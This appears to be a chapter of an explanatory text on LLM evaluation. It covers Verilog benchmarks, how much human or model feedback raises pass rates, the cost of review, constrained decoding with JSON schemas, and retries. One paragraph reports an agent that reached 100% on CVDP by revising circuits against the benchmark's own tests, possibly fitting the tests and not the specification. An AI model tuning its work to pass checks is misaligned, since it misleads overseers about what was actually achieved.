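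### CVDP, a harder set of problems

By 2025, the standard exercises had become too easy to show much difference between good systems. *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (Pinckney, Deng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a replacement, CVDP. About 35 hardware engineers wrote 1,313 problems, of which 783 passed checks for errors and ambiguity. The tasks include designing a new circuit, changing an existing one, finding a bug and writing part of a testbench, and the model has no access to the final tests.

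Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest overall score at launch, 34%, and GPT-4.1 scored 29%. Both did far worse on some kinds of problem than on others:

| Task | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Find and fix a bug | 53% | 45% |
| Write a circuit from a specification | 48% | 44% |
| Change an existing circuit | 45% | 37% |
| Write inputs for a test | 25% | 16% |
| Write rules that the circuit must never break | 19% | 12% |
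| Write the code that checks the outputs | 6% | 10% |

Two years after the first experiment, language models were still weakest at writing tests. They scored lowest on the code that decides whether an output is right, where misunderstanding the specification does the most damage.

*Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (Yubeaton, Garg and Hegde, 2026) tested newer models on CVDP in March. The first column covers problems that a model answers in one go. The other columns cover a separate group of problems meant for agents, which the models attempted with and without tools.

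| Model | One answer | Agent problems, no tools | Agent problems, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.6% | 47.4% | 42.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.7% | 36.7% | 43.5% |
| GPT Codex-5.3 | 49.7% | 42.0% | 45.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.4% | 34.1% | 21.7% |
| MiniMax | 33.1% | 23.9% | 23.6% |

The rise from 34% to 58.6% probably overstates the progress. The percentages in the first column are consistent with a set of 302 problems, about the number left after excluding the three test-writing categories, which need commercial software. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's launch results average about 43% on the other five categories. If the newer models faced only those five, the best score rose by about 15 points in a year, and the progress on writing tests is unknown.

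Access to a compiler and a simulator helped two of the five models, hurt two and made almost no difference to MiniMax. With tools, a model had to find the files itself and edit them by typing commands, and 39% of Kimi K2.5's runs crashed. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lower with tools, but a prompt that prescribed fixed steps, from reading every file to checking the result, brought it back to 47.6%, level with its score without tools. With that prompt, 64% of its successful runs included a simulation, compared with 41% of its failed runs. Simulation may have helped it catch mistakes, but it may also have been more likely to reach that stage on easier problems.

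Later results come mostly from specialised systems. *RTL-Interact* (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to work with design tools, and by October it solved 48.7% of CVDP problems on one attempt and 68.9% within five attempts. *Kolpona* (2026), published in November, combined a modified 27-billion-parameter model with several agents. It solved 46 of 78 CVDP problems (59.0%) that ask for a circuit from a specification, compared with 37.2% for the original model on its own. With so few problems, the margin of error is more than ten points either way. The same system scored 94.9% on VerilogEval and 92.0% on RTLLM, so these older sets leave little room to measure improvement compared with CVDP.

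Yu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution*, report an agent that solved 100% of the CVDP problems. The agent received the output of CVDP's own tests after each attempt and revised its circuits until they passed, which took up to 82 rounds. After the first round, it had solved 23.9% of the problems. The researchers warn that the agent may have fitted its circuits to the tests instead of to the specification. The 100% therefore can't be compared with scores from models that never saw the tests.

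### Larger designs

VerilogEval's solutions average 16 lines of code, and the longest has 65. Yin and colleagues therefore built seven larger designs, including a processor and an accelerator for image recognition. These designs have several connected parts and average about 780 lines. The team wrote the final tests by hand.

With at least 25 calls and $1.30 for each design, GPT-5.4 got only one of the seven right when it started afresh each time, and two when it could revise its work after errors. But it completed all seven within an automated process that turned the specification first into a plan of the parts and their connections, then into a detailed description of each part, and finally into Verilog. It finished the processor in 802 seconds without any messages from an engineer.

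The same people designed the process and chose the seven designs, so the process may do less well on others. Even so, the comparison suggests that much of GPT-5.4's difficulty with large circuits came from organising the work. In 2023 the engineer organised the work for ChatGPT-4 by splitting the processor into topics and copying the growing specification from one conversation to the next.

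## How much human feedback raises pass rates

In the 2023 circuit experiment, ChatGPT-4 produced 10 compliant circuits out of 24 with error messages alone and 20 once a person gave hints. Human help won't always double the number of successes, because the gain depends on how many outputs fail at first and how many of those a comment can fix. Some of the fixed outputs would also have passed on a second attempt without the comment.

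### The recovery calculation

If a share *P* of outputs passes at first, and a share *R* of the failures recovers after feedback, the new pass rate is

*P* + (1 − *P*)*R*.

Suppose *P* is 40% and *R* is 30%. Out of 100 outputs, 40 pass and 60 fail. Feedback fixes 18 of the 60, so the pass rate rises to 58%.

The same recovery rate adds fewer points to a stronger model's pass rate. If *P* is 80%, only 20 of 100 outputs fail, and correcting 30% of them adds six points, compared with 18 when *P* is 40%. The formula also assumes that every failure gets feedback and that the outputs that passed stay unchanged, so someone has to check all 100 outputs to find the failures.

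If a model passes a fraction *P* of tasks at first, and each round of feedback fixes a constant fraction *R* of the remaining failures, its pass rate after *k* rounds is 1 − (1 − *P*)(1 − *R*)<sup>*k*</sup>. In practice the recovery rate, *R*, falls because the easy failures are fixed first. In *In-Place Feedback*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, repeated comments on hard maths problems. It solved 55.0% at first and 68.4% after one comment, a recovery rate of 30%. At that rate it would have reached 98% after nine comments, but it reached 86.2%, and the ninth comment fixed only about 3% of the remaining failures.

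### Separating the comment from the second attempt

A comment gives the model up to four things at once, and each needs its own comparison:

| What the model gets | What the shop owner might send | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Another attempt | The original request again | Two attempts against one |
| The news that something is wrong | "This breaks one of my conditions" | This message against a silent retry |
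| The place of the fault | "It's too long" | This message against the bare verdict |
| The answer | A finished description of 75 words | Results with and without this step |

*On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) included such a control. Four models each tried to solve 50 sliding-tile puzzles (eight numbered tiles on a 3-by-3 board) without tools. A model that failed got up to three more attempts under each of three conditions. In the first, it received the board as it stood before its mistake, as if it were a new puzzle. In the second, it also received a description of the mistake. In the third, it received both of these and the number of moves in the shortest solution.

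GPT-5 Thinking, with its best prompt, rose from 30% to 68% when it had all of this information. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle at first and nine (18%) after the retries without any comment, and more information never took it higher. GPT-5 mini also peaked at 18% without comments. An experiment with no silent retry would have credited the comments with these gains. (The retry did more than repeat the question, since the model kept its progress from the failed attempt.)

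Feedback that includes the correct answer can distort a recovery rate even more. In *InterFeedback* (Zhao, Pei and colleagues, 2025), a person gave four models up to three comments on each of 120 problems, mostly visual puzzles. The first was a simple pointer, the second a longer explanation, and the third contained the correct answer. After the third comment, all four models had given the correct answer to every problem they first got wrong.

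The first two rounds are more informative, but most of the questions had four options, so a model that guesses at random among the other three after a wrong first choice will be right a third of the time. After a second wrong choice, guessing between the remaining two will be right half the time.

| | Right at first | Errors corrected by the first comment | Remaining errors corrected by the second |
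|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.3% | 37.1% | 49% |
| OpenAI o1 | 46.7% | 39.1% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 38.3% | 41.9% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 32.5% | 37.0% | 31% |
| Random choice among untried options | | 33% | 50% |

The person's explanations therefore helped little more than eliminating wrong options would have, and sometimes less. Zhao and colleagues also saw o1 give different wrong answers to the same question in two runs and then work through the other options. Open-ended tasks have no options to eliminate, so fixing a wrong answer there is better evidence that the comment helped.

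### UpBench and 322 freelance jobs

The largest test of expert feedback on ordinary paid work is *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which uses 322 jobs that clients had paid for on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. The jobs span eight fields, from software to translation. Many of the posts read like specifications. For example, one asks for six advantages and three disadvantages of a product, each in fewer than 42 characters.

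Experienced freelancers wrote a rubric of 5 to 20 criteria for each job and labeled each criterion as critical, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A job counted as complete only if the work met every critical and important criterion. Three agents attempted the jobs. When an agent failed, a freelancer commented on each criterion, and the agent could revise its work.

| Model | Completed alone | Completed after one round of feedback | Retried failures that recovered |
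|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 19.0% |

One round of expert comments raised pass rates by 11 to 14 percentage points, but about four in five of the retried jobs still failed. The recovery formula gives slightly higher totals, such as 53.8% for Claude, because not every failed job got a second attempt. The published rates imply that Claude retried about 159 of its 194 failed jobs and completed 37 on the second attempt.

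The results also varied by type of job. The first figure in each pair is for the agent alone, and the second includes the retries:

| Type of job | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web and software development | 68% → 84% | 58% → 74% | 53% → 63% |
| Sales and marketing | 32% → 47% | 17% → 31% | 7% → 24% |
| Accounting and consulting | 31% → 42% | 15% → 24% | 21% → 31% |
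| Translation | 17% → 33% | 25% → 42% | 8% → 17% |
| Administrative support | 21% → 27% | 6% → 15% | 6% → 18% |

With feedback, Claude fixed about half of its failed jobs in software but only about one in twelve in administrative support. Some categories are tiny, such as translation, which had 12 jobs, so Claude's gain there is two jobs. Still, feedback seems to work best where the model could nearly do the job already. The agents also had no web access and only simple tools for reading text attachments, and feedback could not supply the missing tools. Most of the sales and marketing jobs were in lead generation and telemarketing, which usually require searching for potential customers.

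Yi and colleagues acknowledge that they never gave the agents a second attempt without comments, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the comments. They also didn't measure how often two graders would agree, which matters when a single criterion can decide whether a job is complete.

Upwork sells freelancers' work, so it benefits from a finding that AI does better with their help. That is no reason to disbelieve the numbers, but the study lacks a control that could have made the freelancers' contribution look smaller. The company also chose simple, well-defined jobs with a fixed price and a single deliverable. Success rates across its whole marketplace would probably have been lower, both before and after feedback.

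### Comments written by a model

Human comments are expensive and hard to reproduce, so most experiments have a model play the user. MINT (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) did this with 586 problems in reasoning, coding and household tasks in a text-based simulator. In the baseline, a model had up to five turns and could run code and propose two solutions. If the first was wrong, the simulated user replied only "Your answer is wrong." In the other condition, GPT-4 also commented on the model's work.

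This baseline already gives the model a second attempt and tells it that the first one failed, so any further gain comes from the content of the comments. With comments, GPT-3.5 rose from 36.2% to 51.4%, Claude 2 from 39.9% to 50.0% and Claude Instant from 45.9% to 52.4%. When GPT-4 commented on its own work, its score fell from 69.5% to 68.8%.

Wang and colleagues also compared GPT-4's feedback with human feedback. GPT-3.5 solved 32.7% of problems after one turn of human feedback and 33.6% after one turn of GPT-4's. Human judges rated 91.2% of GPT-4's feedback as at least as helpful as the human feedback. So even in 2023, a strong model could replace a human commenter on problems with a definite answer.

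Comments from weaker models often failed to help. GPT-3.5's score fell by 10.4 points with comments from a version of GPT-3.5 that had a longer context window, and by 14.0 with comments from Llama 2 70B Chat. However, comments from CodeLlama 34B Instruct raised the score by 3.2 points, even though it solved fewer problems than either of those models. How well a model solved problems was therefore a poor guide to how useful its comments were.

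### WatchPoint

*WatchPoint* (Yang, Yang and Liu, 2026) uses a model to investigate web pages that fail a test, much as a developer would usually do by clicking around in a browser. After a failed first attempt, the model writes one script that operates the page and another that inspects the files and servers. The coding model then receives the raw findings (for example, that a layout property has the value "wrap") along with the test errors.

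The test set had 50 web projects of 20 tasks each. Later tasks build on earlier ones, so a model that fails a task twice forfeits the rest of the project. The simulated user gave feedback on 28 projects where inspecting the page seemed likely to help. On those projects, the coding model MiniMax M2.7 fixed 38 of the 66 tasks it had failed (57.6%), compared with 45.1% when it had only the test errors. With so few tasks, the margin of error on 57.6% is about 12 points either way, so the difference could be due to chance.

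The results for all 50 projects are less encouraging:

| Coding model | Simulated user | Passed on first attempt | Passed within two attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | None | 18.0% | 26.6% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | GLM-5 | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 27.9% |
| GLM-5 | None | 25.0% | 44.5% |
| GLM-5 | GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 37.7% |

The recovery rate rose by 12.5 points, but the overall rate rose by only 1.5. Most tasks never reached a second attempt, because the model either passed them on the first or had already forfeited them. One early failure can also forfeit up to 19 later tasks in a project, which easily outweighs several recoveries.

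For GLM-5, the stronger coding model, the overall pass rate fell by 6.8 points. Yang and colleagues suggest that extra diagnostics distract a model that can already correct itself using the test errors. The evidence for this is thin, because the simulated user acts only after a failed first attempt and so can't explain why GLM-5's first-attempt rate was also three points lower in that run. The researchers acknowledge that differences of six points can arise from one run to the next.

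Individual cases show more clearly that a wrong comment can do harm. In one project, the scripts checked the wrong network port and reported server errors unrelated to the code. MiniMax M2.7 spent its whole second attempt changing the build configuration and completed none of the 20 tasks, compared with 15 in a run without the simulated user. In an earlier version of the system, GLM-5 interpreted the findings before passing them on, and the feedback to the coding model described a calculator page as a blog.

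Two graduate students also took the simulated user's place on five projects. The model recovered 44% of failures after one student's comments and 62% after the other's, or 12 of 22 together. Yang and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence that their system's feedback is about as good as a person's. But 12 of 22 is compatible with the 45.1% for test errors alone, and some of the recoveries can't be due to the comments. One student wrote "I think it's fine" about a calculator that had just failed its tests, and "this site can't be reached" about a form. The next attempt passed in both cases, but the model still had the test errors and another try.

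The student with the higher rate wrote more specific comments, pointing out, for example, that a side panel was not stacked below the main text on small screens. This is only weak evidence that detail helps, because it comes from two people.

Simulating a user is harder when the user has preferences of their own. A recorded reply may make no sense after a different agent's work, so *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) modelled what the users in 89 real coding sessions wanted and under what conditions they would ask for it. Which of five models ranked first as a coding agent depended on how users stated and developed their requests. When 16 people replayed their own sessions with different agents, 14 changed their ranking of the models. A gain measured with one simulated user may therefore not carry over to a person who gives instructions differently.

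### Why models don't take up corrections

Choi and colleagues describe three ways a revision can go wrong. The model may break something that was right, ignore the comment, or make the requested change but not adjust what depends on it. They measured all three on logic puzzles in which clues determine the contents of a grid. A program compared each of the model's grids with the solution and listed up to four wrong cells with their correct values.

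Three small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, kept more than 90% of their correct cells from one round to the next. As the conversation went on, they became less likely to fix the wrong cells that the comment named. They rarely corrected wrong cells that the comment didn't name, and fixed fewer than one in ten of these by the later rounds.

A complete solution needs every cell, so keeping 90% isn't enough. Small losses compound over many cells, as they do over many constraints. Similarly, when the shop owner asks for a shorter description and gets one without the word "leakproof", she has to check all five conditions again, including the four she didn't mention.

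Choi and colleagues propose editing the faulty sentence directly, deleting whatever depends on it, and letting the model continue from there. On a set of difficult science questions, Qwen2.5 7B reached 46.0% after nine rounds of ordinary comments and 69.1% after nine rounds of edits. It reached 61.1% when it received the edited text as a message in the ordinary conversation. Much of the gain therefore came from the edit itself, and the rest from removing the old mistakes from the model's context.

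An edit also gives the model more help than a comment does, and it would count as the person's work under the rules of the circuit experiment. But editing can be less tiring than commenting. Fifteen people who had written scientific papers used both methods to improve summaries of papers they knew. They rated editing higher on all five questions, with the largest difference on fatigue. They complained that when they used ordinary comments, the model repeated mistakes, changed passages they hadn't mentioned and undid edits they had accepted. They rated a combination of the two methods highest, and several described using comments to reorganise the text and edits to fix details.

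The experiments used only open-weight models of up to 70 billion parameters, because the method requires a model to continue from altered text, which most commercial services don't support. The leading models may act on comments more reliably than those tested.

### When a person sees the fault but not its cause

Human feedback can also fail to raise the pass rate even when the model tries to act on every comment. In *The Observability Gap* (Wang and Wang, 2026), a Claude-based agent wrote code for a 3D scene with a house, two or three trees and one or two cars. A person saw only the finished picture and commented on what was wrong. A scene passed if it was complete, everything stood on the ground, nothing overlapped and the sizes were plausible.

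They tried three levels of detail in the instructions, with ten runs each. None of the 30 runs passed, and all of them failed on overlaps. In the clearest example, three runs went like this:

1. The code checked each new object for collisions with everything in the scene, including the ground. Since every tree touches the ground, every position counted as a collision. The program ran out of time, and the picture had no trees or cars.
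2. The person commented that objects were missing. The agent rewrote the placement code and left the house out of the collision check. The trees and cars appeared, but some overlapped the house.
3. The person commented on the overlap. The agent put everything back into the collision check, and the trees and cars disappeared again.

Both comments were accurate, but neither identified the ground as part of the problem, because its role in the failure isn't visible in the picture. Wang and Wang then added one instruction, to leave the ground out of the collision check. In three separate tests, the agent produced a successful scene within three cycles.

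The experiment had one task and one evaluator, so it can't show how common this problem is. The most detailed instructions told the agent to check for collisions with all objects in the scene, so the agent that included the ground was following its specification literally. The added instruction corrected the specification as much as the code. Still, somebody had to know how the code worked to write that instruction, and the arrangement was supposed to spare the person from reading the code.

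### Corrections on the next task

Even a successful correction may last only as long as the conversation. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, collected 142 cases in which a coding agent's behaviour conflicted with a correction from its user. All came from one person's work over about two months. From these they built 19 new tasks with 29 checks for habits the user had asked for, such as deleting temporary files. The tasks themselves didn't mention the habits. Six models attempted them with different kinds of access to the old corrections:

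| What the agent had | Checks passed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.6% |
| Past corrections retrieved by a memory system | 42.5% |
| The rules relevant to the task, in plain language | 54.0% |
| All 29 rules, in plain language | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules, with explicit conditions and a check of the result | 70.1% |

Agents with the memory system failed 57.5% of the checks. Poor retrieval explains only part of this, since agents given every rule still failed 45%. In some cases, an agent repeated the rule in its plan and then didn't follow it. Agents will often fail to follow a correction even after acknowledging it.

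TellOnce is based on the version with checks. It turns a user's corrections into rules and, where possible, tests the agent's work against them before delivery. In a larger experiment with simulated users, GPT-5.6 Sol broke at least one learned preference in 39.2% of responses on one set of tasks with TellOnce, compared with 81.5% with the best competing memory system. Its task scores hardly changed. One correction can therefore save the user several later ones, but the user still needs to check responses for violations.

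### Do stronger models gain more?

In UpBench, Claude Sonnet 4 completed twice as many jobs as GPT-5 without feedback. Feedback then raised Claude's pass rate by fewer points because Claude had fewer failures left to fix. Feedback fixed a slightly larger share of Claude's retried failures (23.3% against 19.0% for GPT-5), but that difference is small enough to be chance.

*SWE-Together* (2026) turns recorded coding sessions into tasks with a simulated user, who steps in only under conditions taken from the original session. Zhou and colleagues scored the quality of the first and final versions on 49 of these tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna improved from 36.4 to 57.6, a gain of 21.2 points, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the stronger model, improved from 37.0 to 62.8, a gain of 25.8. Their similar starting scores make the gains easier to compare. The simulated user also clarifies the requirements, so the gains reflect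 new information as well as corrections. There was no control to measure how much of the improvement a plain retry would have achieved.

The same pattern is more extreme on the sliding-tile puzzles. GPT-5 Thinking gained 38 points with the fullest feedback, while Llama 3.1 8B solved no puzzles with or without it, which suggests that a model needs enough ability to act on a comment.

First-attempt scores are an imperfect guide to how well a model uses feedback. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o comment on small models' errors in visual maths. InternVL2 8B answered 38.1% of all the problems correctly at first and corrected 49.6% of its tested errors. Qwen2-VL 7B answered only 22.5% correctly but corrected 66.8% of its tested errors. Each model was correcting its own errors, so the two sets of problems differed, and Qwen2-VL may have failed on easier ones. Qwen2-VL corrected more of its errors,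 72.2%, when it was told only that its answer was wrong.

Stronger models probably make better use of good feedback, but good feedback for them is harder to find. GPT-4 gained nothing from its own comments. A comment helps when it supplies information the model lacks, such as a client's taste or the contents of a file it can't open, or points out a fact about its own code that it overlooked. As models improve, fewer people will be able to find faults the models missed, but users will still know best what they want.

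### What the person's time costs

In MINT, a human comment took 96 seconds on average, which Wang and colleagues priced at about 90 cents. MINT's problems were short and had known answers. Reviewing a freelance job against 20 criteria takes longer, and the reviewer has to read the jobs that pass as well as the ones that fail.

Yi and colleagues give a formula for when the expense is worthwhile. If a method succeeds with probability *s* and costs *c*, its expected value on a task worth *V* is *sV* − *c*. A more expensive method with a higher success rate is better once the task is worth more than

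*V*\* = (difference in cost) / (difference in success rate).

Suppose checking a job and writing comments costs $10 on average, and Claude's own cost is negligible. Feedback raised Claude's completion rate by 11.5 points, so it pays for itself on jobs worth more than $10 / 0.115, or about $87. Suppose also that a freelancer would do the whole job for $60 and succeed 95% of the time. The freelancer costs $50 more than feedback and has a success rate 43.8 points higher than Claude with feedback, so hiring the freelancer is better than giving feedback on jobs worth more than $50 / 0.438, or about $114. Feedback is therefore the best choice only on jobs worth between $87 and $114. If feedback costs $15 instead of $10, it is never the best choice. Claude alone is better on jobs worth less than about $109, and the freelancer is better on the rest.

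These prices are invented, and the formula understates the value of checking for two reasons. It sets the value of a failed job at zero, though a faulty financial report can do damage, and it omits the option of passing a job to a freelancer when a reviewer finds a failure. However, if a plain retry would have produced half of the 11.5 points, the comments added less than six, and the threshold for them rises from $87 to about $174.

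In the WatchPoint study, each student spent about two hours on the five projects, including the time the agent was working, and received $60 or a meal of that value. The students' 22 comments preceded 12 recoveries, about two more than the 45.1% recovery rate for test errors alone would predict. This suggests a cost of around $60 per extra recovery, though with numbers this small the true figure could be far higher or lower. The automated scripts took about 15 seconds per failure and added less than 2% to the cost of running the coding model.

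## Securing compliance without a person

Paying a person to check every output against every criterion can easily cost more than the corrections are worth, so developers often use software instead. They can restrict the model to the required format, give it more attempts, run tests and return the errors to it, or accept its report that the work is done.

### How a schema rules out tokens

Suppose the shop owner's website needs each product as a JSON record with a name and a price. She specifies in a JSON schema, a standard notation for a record's fields and their types, that the name must be text and the price must be a number. A model that has only been asked to follow the schema may still write the price as "$24.95", which is text, and the website will reject the record.

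Constrained decoding prevents this error by limiting the model's choice of each token. Software first turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for building valid text. In simplified form, hers is:

record → `{"name":` text `, "price":` number `}`

number → digits, or digits `.` digits

Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, describe the loop that follows:

1. Find the current position in the grammar from what the model has written so far.
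2. List the tokens that the grammar allows next.
3. Have the model compute its usual probabilities, and set those of all other tokens to zero.
4. Draw one of the remaining tokens, add it to the text and start again.

The remaining probabilities have to add up to 100%, so the software rescales them:

P(token *i*, constrained) = P(token *i*) / (sum of P(token *j*) over all allowed tokens *j*).

Suppose the model has written the name and is about to write the price:

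| Next token | Model alone | With the grammar |
|---|---|---|
| A quotation mark, which starts a text value | 50% | 0% |
| $ | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 75% |
| 1 | 10% | 25% |

The grammar makes every record valid, provided the model finishes before it reaches its length limit, whereas 60% of records would be invalid without it. But a quarter of the records now have a price that starts with 1, although the bottle costs 24.95. The website will accept a wrong price such as 19.95 because it is a valid number.

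The grammar also checks only one token at a time, which can cause an error. In a hypothetical example from Geng and colleagues, a model is about to write 89,000 where the schema allows only digits. The software blocks the comma, and the model writes 890000 instead of 89000.

### Valid records with wrong values

In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) measured form and content separately. Chavan ran five small models on 14 tasks, such as extracting the items from a receipt, with and without constrained decoding. The constrained results below come from XGrammar, one of two engines (programs that enforce the grammar) tested.

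| Model | Valid, free | Valid, constrained | Content score, free | Content score, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 92.9% | 100% | 0.871 | 0.943 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 78.6% | 100% | 0.771 | 0.986 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.6% | 100% | 0.777 | 0.991 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 92.9% | 100% | 0.929 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3 4B | 100% | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Most of the gain in content came from cases like the receipt, where two models had read the prices correctly but written them as text. Constrained decoding didn't help where a model had left out part of the task. One request called for a web search and then an email, and Qwen3 0.6B wrote only the search. The schema required at least one action, so the output was valid. A schema requiring two actions would have forced the model to write a second, though not necessarily a useful one. Llama 3.2 1B wrote both actions, but the body of its email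 was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." The output got full marks because the scoring checked only that the email had a body.

Constraints can also make the content worse. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) had Qwen2.5 1.5B turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. Every entry was valid both when the prompt merely asked for JSON and when decoding was constrained, but the share of correct entries fell from 91.5% to 48.0% with constrained decoding. Nearly all the errors were in the duration. For example, a request for a 30-minute meeting became an entry for 180 minutes, which a calendar would accept.

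Ray tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on a broader set of tasks. Constrained decoding raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, while the share of correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. Outputs that were both correct and usable fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%, because many of the correct answers produced without constrained decoding were in records that software couldn't read. The increase in valid but wrong outputs, from 49.5% to 88.9%, was more serious because these errors pass unnoticed, whereas an invalid record triggers an error message and perhaps a retry.

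Large models have the same gap between form and content. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a schema, a question and a source text such as an article or a meeting transcript. GPT-5.4 followed the schema in 99.3% of its records, but only 46.9% were correct in every field. The grading was strict enough that "United States" scored zero where the answer key had "American". A human reader would probably accept more than 46.9% of the records, but far fewer than 99.3%.

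### Which schemas the engines can enforce

The guarantee of valid form depends on the engine supporting every feature of the schema. Geng and colleagues tested six engines on a collection of 9,558 real schemas, taken from sources such as public software projects and The Washington Post. These are the shares of schemas for which the output complied, by the number of fields in the schema:

| Engine | 10–30 fields | 30–100 fields | 100–500 fields |
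|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 38% | 13% |
| Guidance | 86% | 69% | 41% |
| Llamacpp | 75% | 57% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 79% | 52% | 28% |
| Outlines | 59% | 29% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 29% | 12% | 9% |

(OpenAI's engine ran with the company's own model, and the other rows used Llama 3.2 1B, so the last row isn't directly comparable.)

Outlines did worse than no engine, mostly because it exceeded a 40-second time limit. OpenAI's figures were low because its engine accepted only 9% of the largest schemas, though its output complied with all of those. Guidance accepted 60% of the largest schemas, and its output complied with 69% of the ones it accepted. OpenAI's approach has an advantage for unattended work, because a developer whose schema is rejected learns about the problem immediately.

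An engine can also accept a schema and then enforce only part of it. On the official JSON Schema test suite, XGrammar let through invalid records in 38 of 45 feature categories and Guidance in one. These results date from early 2025, and the engines may have improved since. But in *STAGE* (2026), XGrammar still couldn't process 53 of 851 schemas. On the other 798, it made the structure of Qwen3 4B's records more accurate but lowered the accuracy of their values from 69.1% to 66.9%.

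### Whether a required format harms reasoning

Researchers disagree about whether requiring a format makes models worse at the task. According to Geng and colleagues, Tam and colleagues reported in 2024 that format restrictions reduced accuracy on reasoning problems, and Will Kurt replied that poor prompts and badly designed schemas had caused the drop. Geng and colleagues then ran the same kinds of problems on Llama 3.1 8B and found that accuracy with every format-enforcing engine they tested was at least as high as without constraints. On school mathematics, it rose from 80.1% to as much as 83.8%. Their schema put a reasoning field before the answer field, so the model could still work through the problem first.

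*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the effect of requesting a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. Across six open-weight models, the request alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and enforcing the format by blocking tokens lowered it by another 1.6. Three recent commercial models lost no accuracy on average from the request. The open-weight models avoided most of the loss when they answered freely first and then converted the answer to the required format.

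Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, found that the effect of a required format on accuracy depends on how close a model is to the limit of its ability. On hard mathematics problems, a long JSON format with fields for each step did not change Claude Sonnet 4.6's score of 89%, but it lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's from 88.7% to 52.5%. An equally detailed prompt that asked for ordinary prose lowered Haiku's score only to 80.7%, so the length of the instructions explains only a small part of the drop. Even the much stronger Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition problems, though that is seven answers out of 133.

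Haiku's result seems to contradict Lee and colleagues, who found that the same model lost no accuracy when asked for JSON. But Fan attributes most of Haiku's drop to answers that hit the length limit, a problem caused by a lengthy format and a tight limit rather than by JSON itself. GPT-4o mini is better evidence that requiring JSON can reduce accuracy, since it lost 28 points even with a limit four times as long. It did worst when it had to submit its answer directly to a software tool. It wrote almost no reasoning in that case, and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%.

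The studies are easier to reconcile if the main danger is that a required format leaves less room for reasoning. Letting the models reason first and format afterwards recovered about 80% of the loss for Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o mini. The shop owner can get most of the benefit of constrained decoding at little risk by applying it only to the final record.

### Planning, self-correction and retries

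A grammar can't enforce a friendly tone, and in practice it is a poor way to enforce a word count. For constraints like these, a developer can ask the model to plan first, have it check its own draft, or generate several drafts and keep one that passes. Vasileva tested each method with three models, on requests with one to twelve constraints.

Planning did nothing. Vasileva compared a prompt that told the model to plan with a prompt of the same length that didn't. The fitted share of constraints met was

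without a plan: 93.0% × 0.948<sup>*k*−1</sup>

with a plan: 90.2% × 0.952<sup>*k*−1</sup>

for *k* constraints. At eight constraints, both formulas give 64%. Two of the models always wrote the plan and the third did so 56% of the time, so they weren't simply ignoring the instruction. This is surprising given how much switching on built-in reasoning raised scores in COMPLEXIF. One possible explanation is that models which already reason before answering gain little from being told to plan.

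In the self-correction trial, each model received its own answer and a request to check and revise it. The share of tasks completed rose by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, and did not rise for Claude 4.7 Opus. DeepSeek had the most failures left to fix, and it had often run out of space or omitted the answer tags. A second pass gives a model another chance to finish and tag its answer, so the extra output, as well as the checking, may have contributed to DeepSeek's gain.

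For retries, Vasileva generated five answers to each request and counted a success if any of them met every constraint. This measure is pass@5. If attempts were independent, a model with a 20% chance of success on one attempt would have a 67% chance with five, a gain of 47 points. The models gained much less than independence predicts:

| Model | Largest gain observed | Gain if attempts were independent |
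|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 22 points | 53 points |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 22 points | 54 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24 points | 51 points |

The five answers to each request nearly always had different wording, but when one failed, the others tended to fail too. A model that has failed a request four times is therefore unlikely to succeed on the fifth attempt.

Overall, self-correction and retries let models handle one or two more constraints before failing more than half of their tasks. Neither method guarantees that any particular answer complies.

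### Why retries need a reliable checker

Vasileva's programs could tell exactly which of the five answers complied. Without such a checker, extra attempts are worth little, because the user still has to choose one. Suppose each of the shop owner's descriptions has an independent 20% chance of complying, and she publishes the first of five that her checker accepts. The checker accepts every compliant description, but it also wrongly accepts some of the others:

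| Faulty descriptions wrongly accepted | Publishes a compliant one | Publishes a faulty one | Publishes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| 10% | 58% | 23% | 19% |
| 50% | 33% | 66% | 1% |

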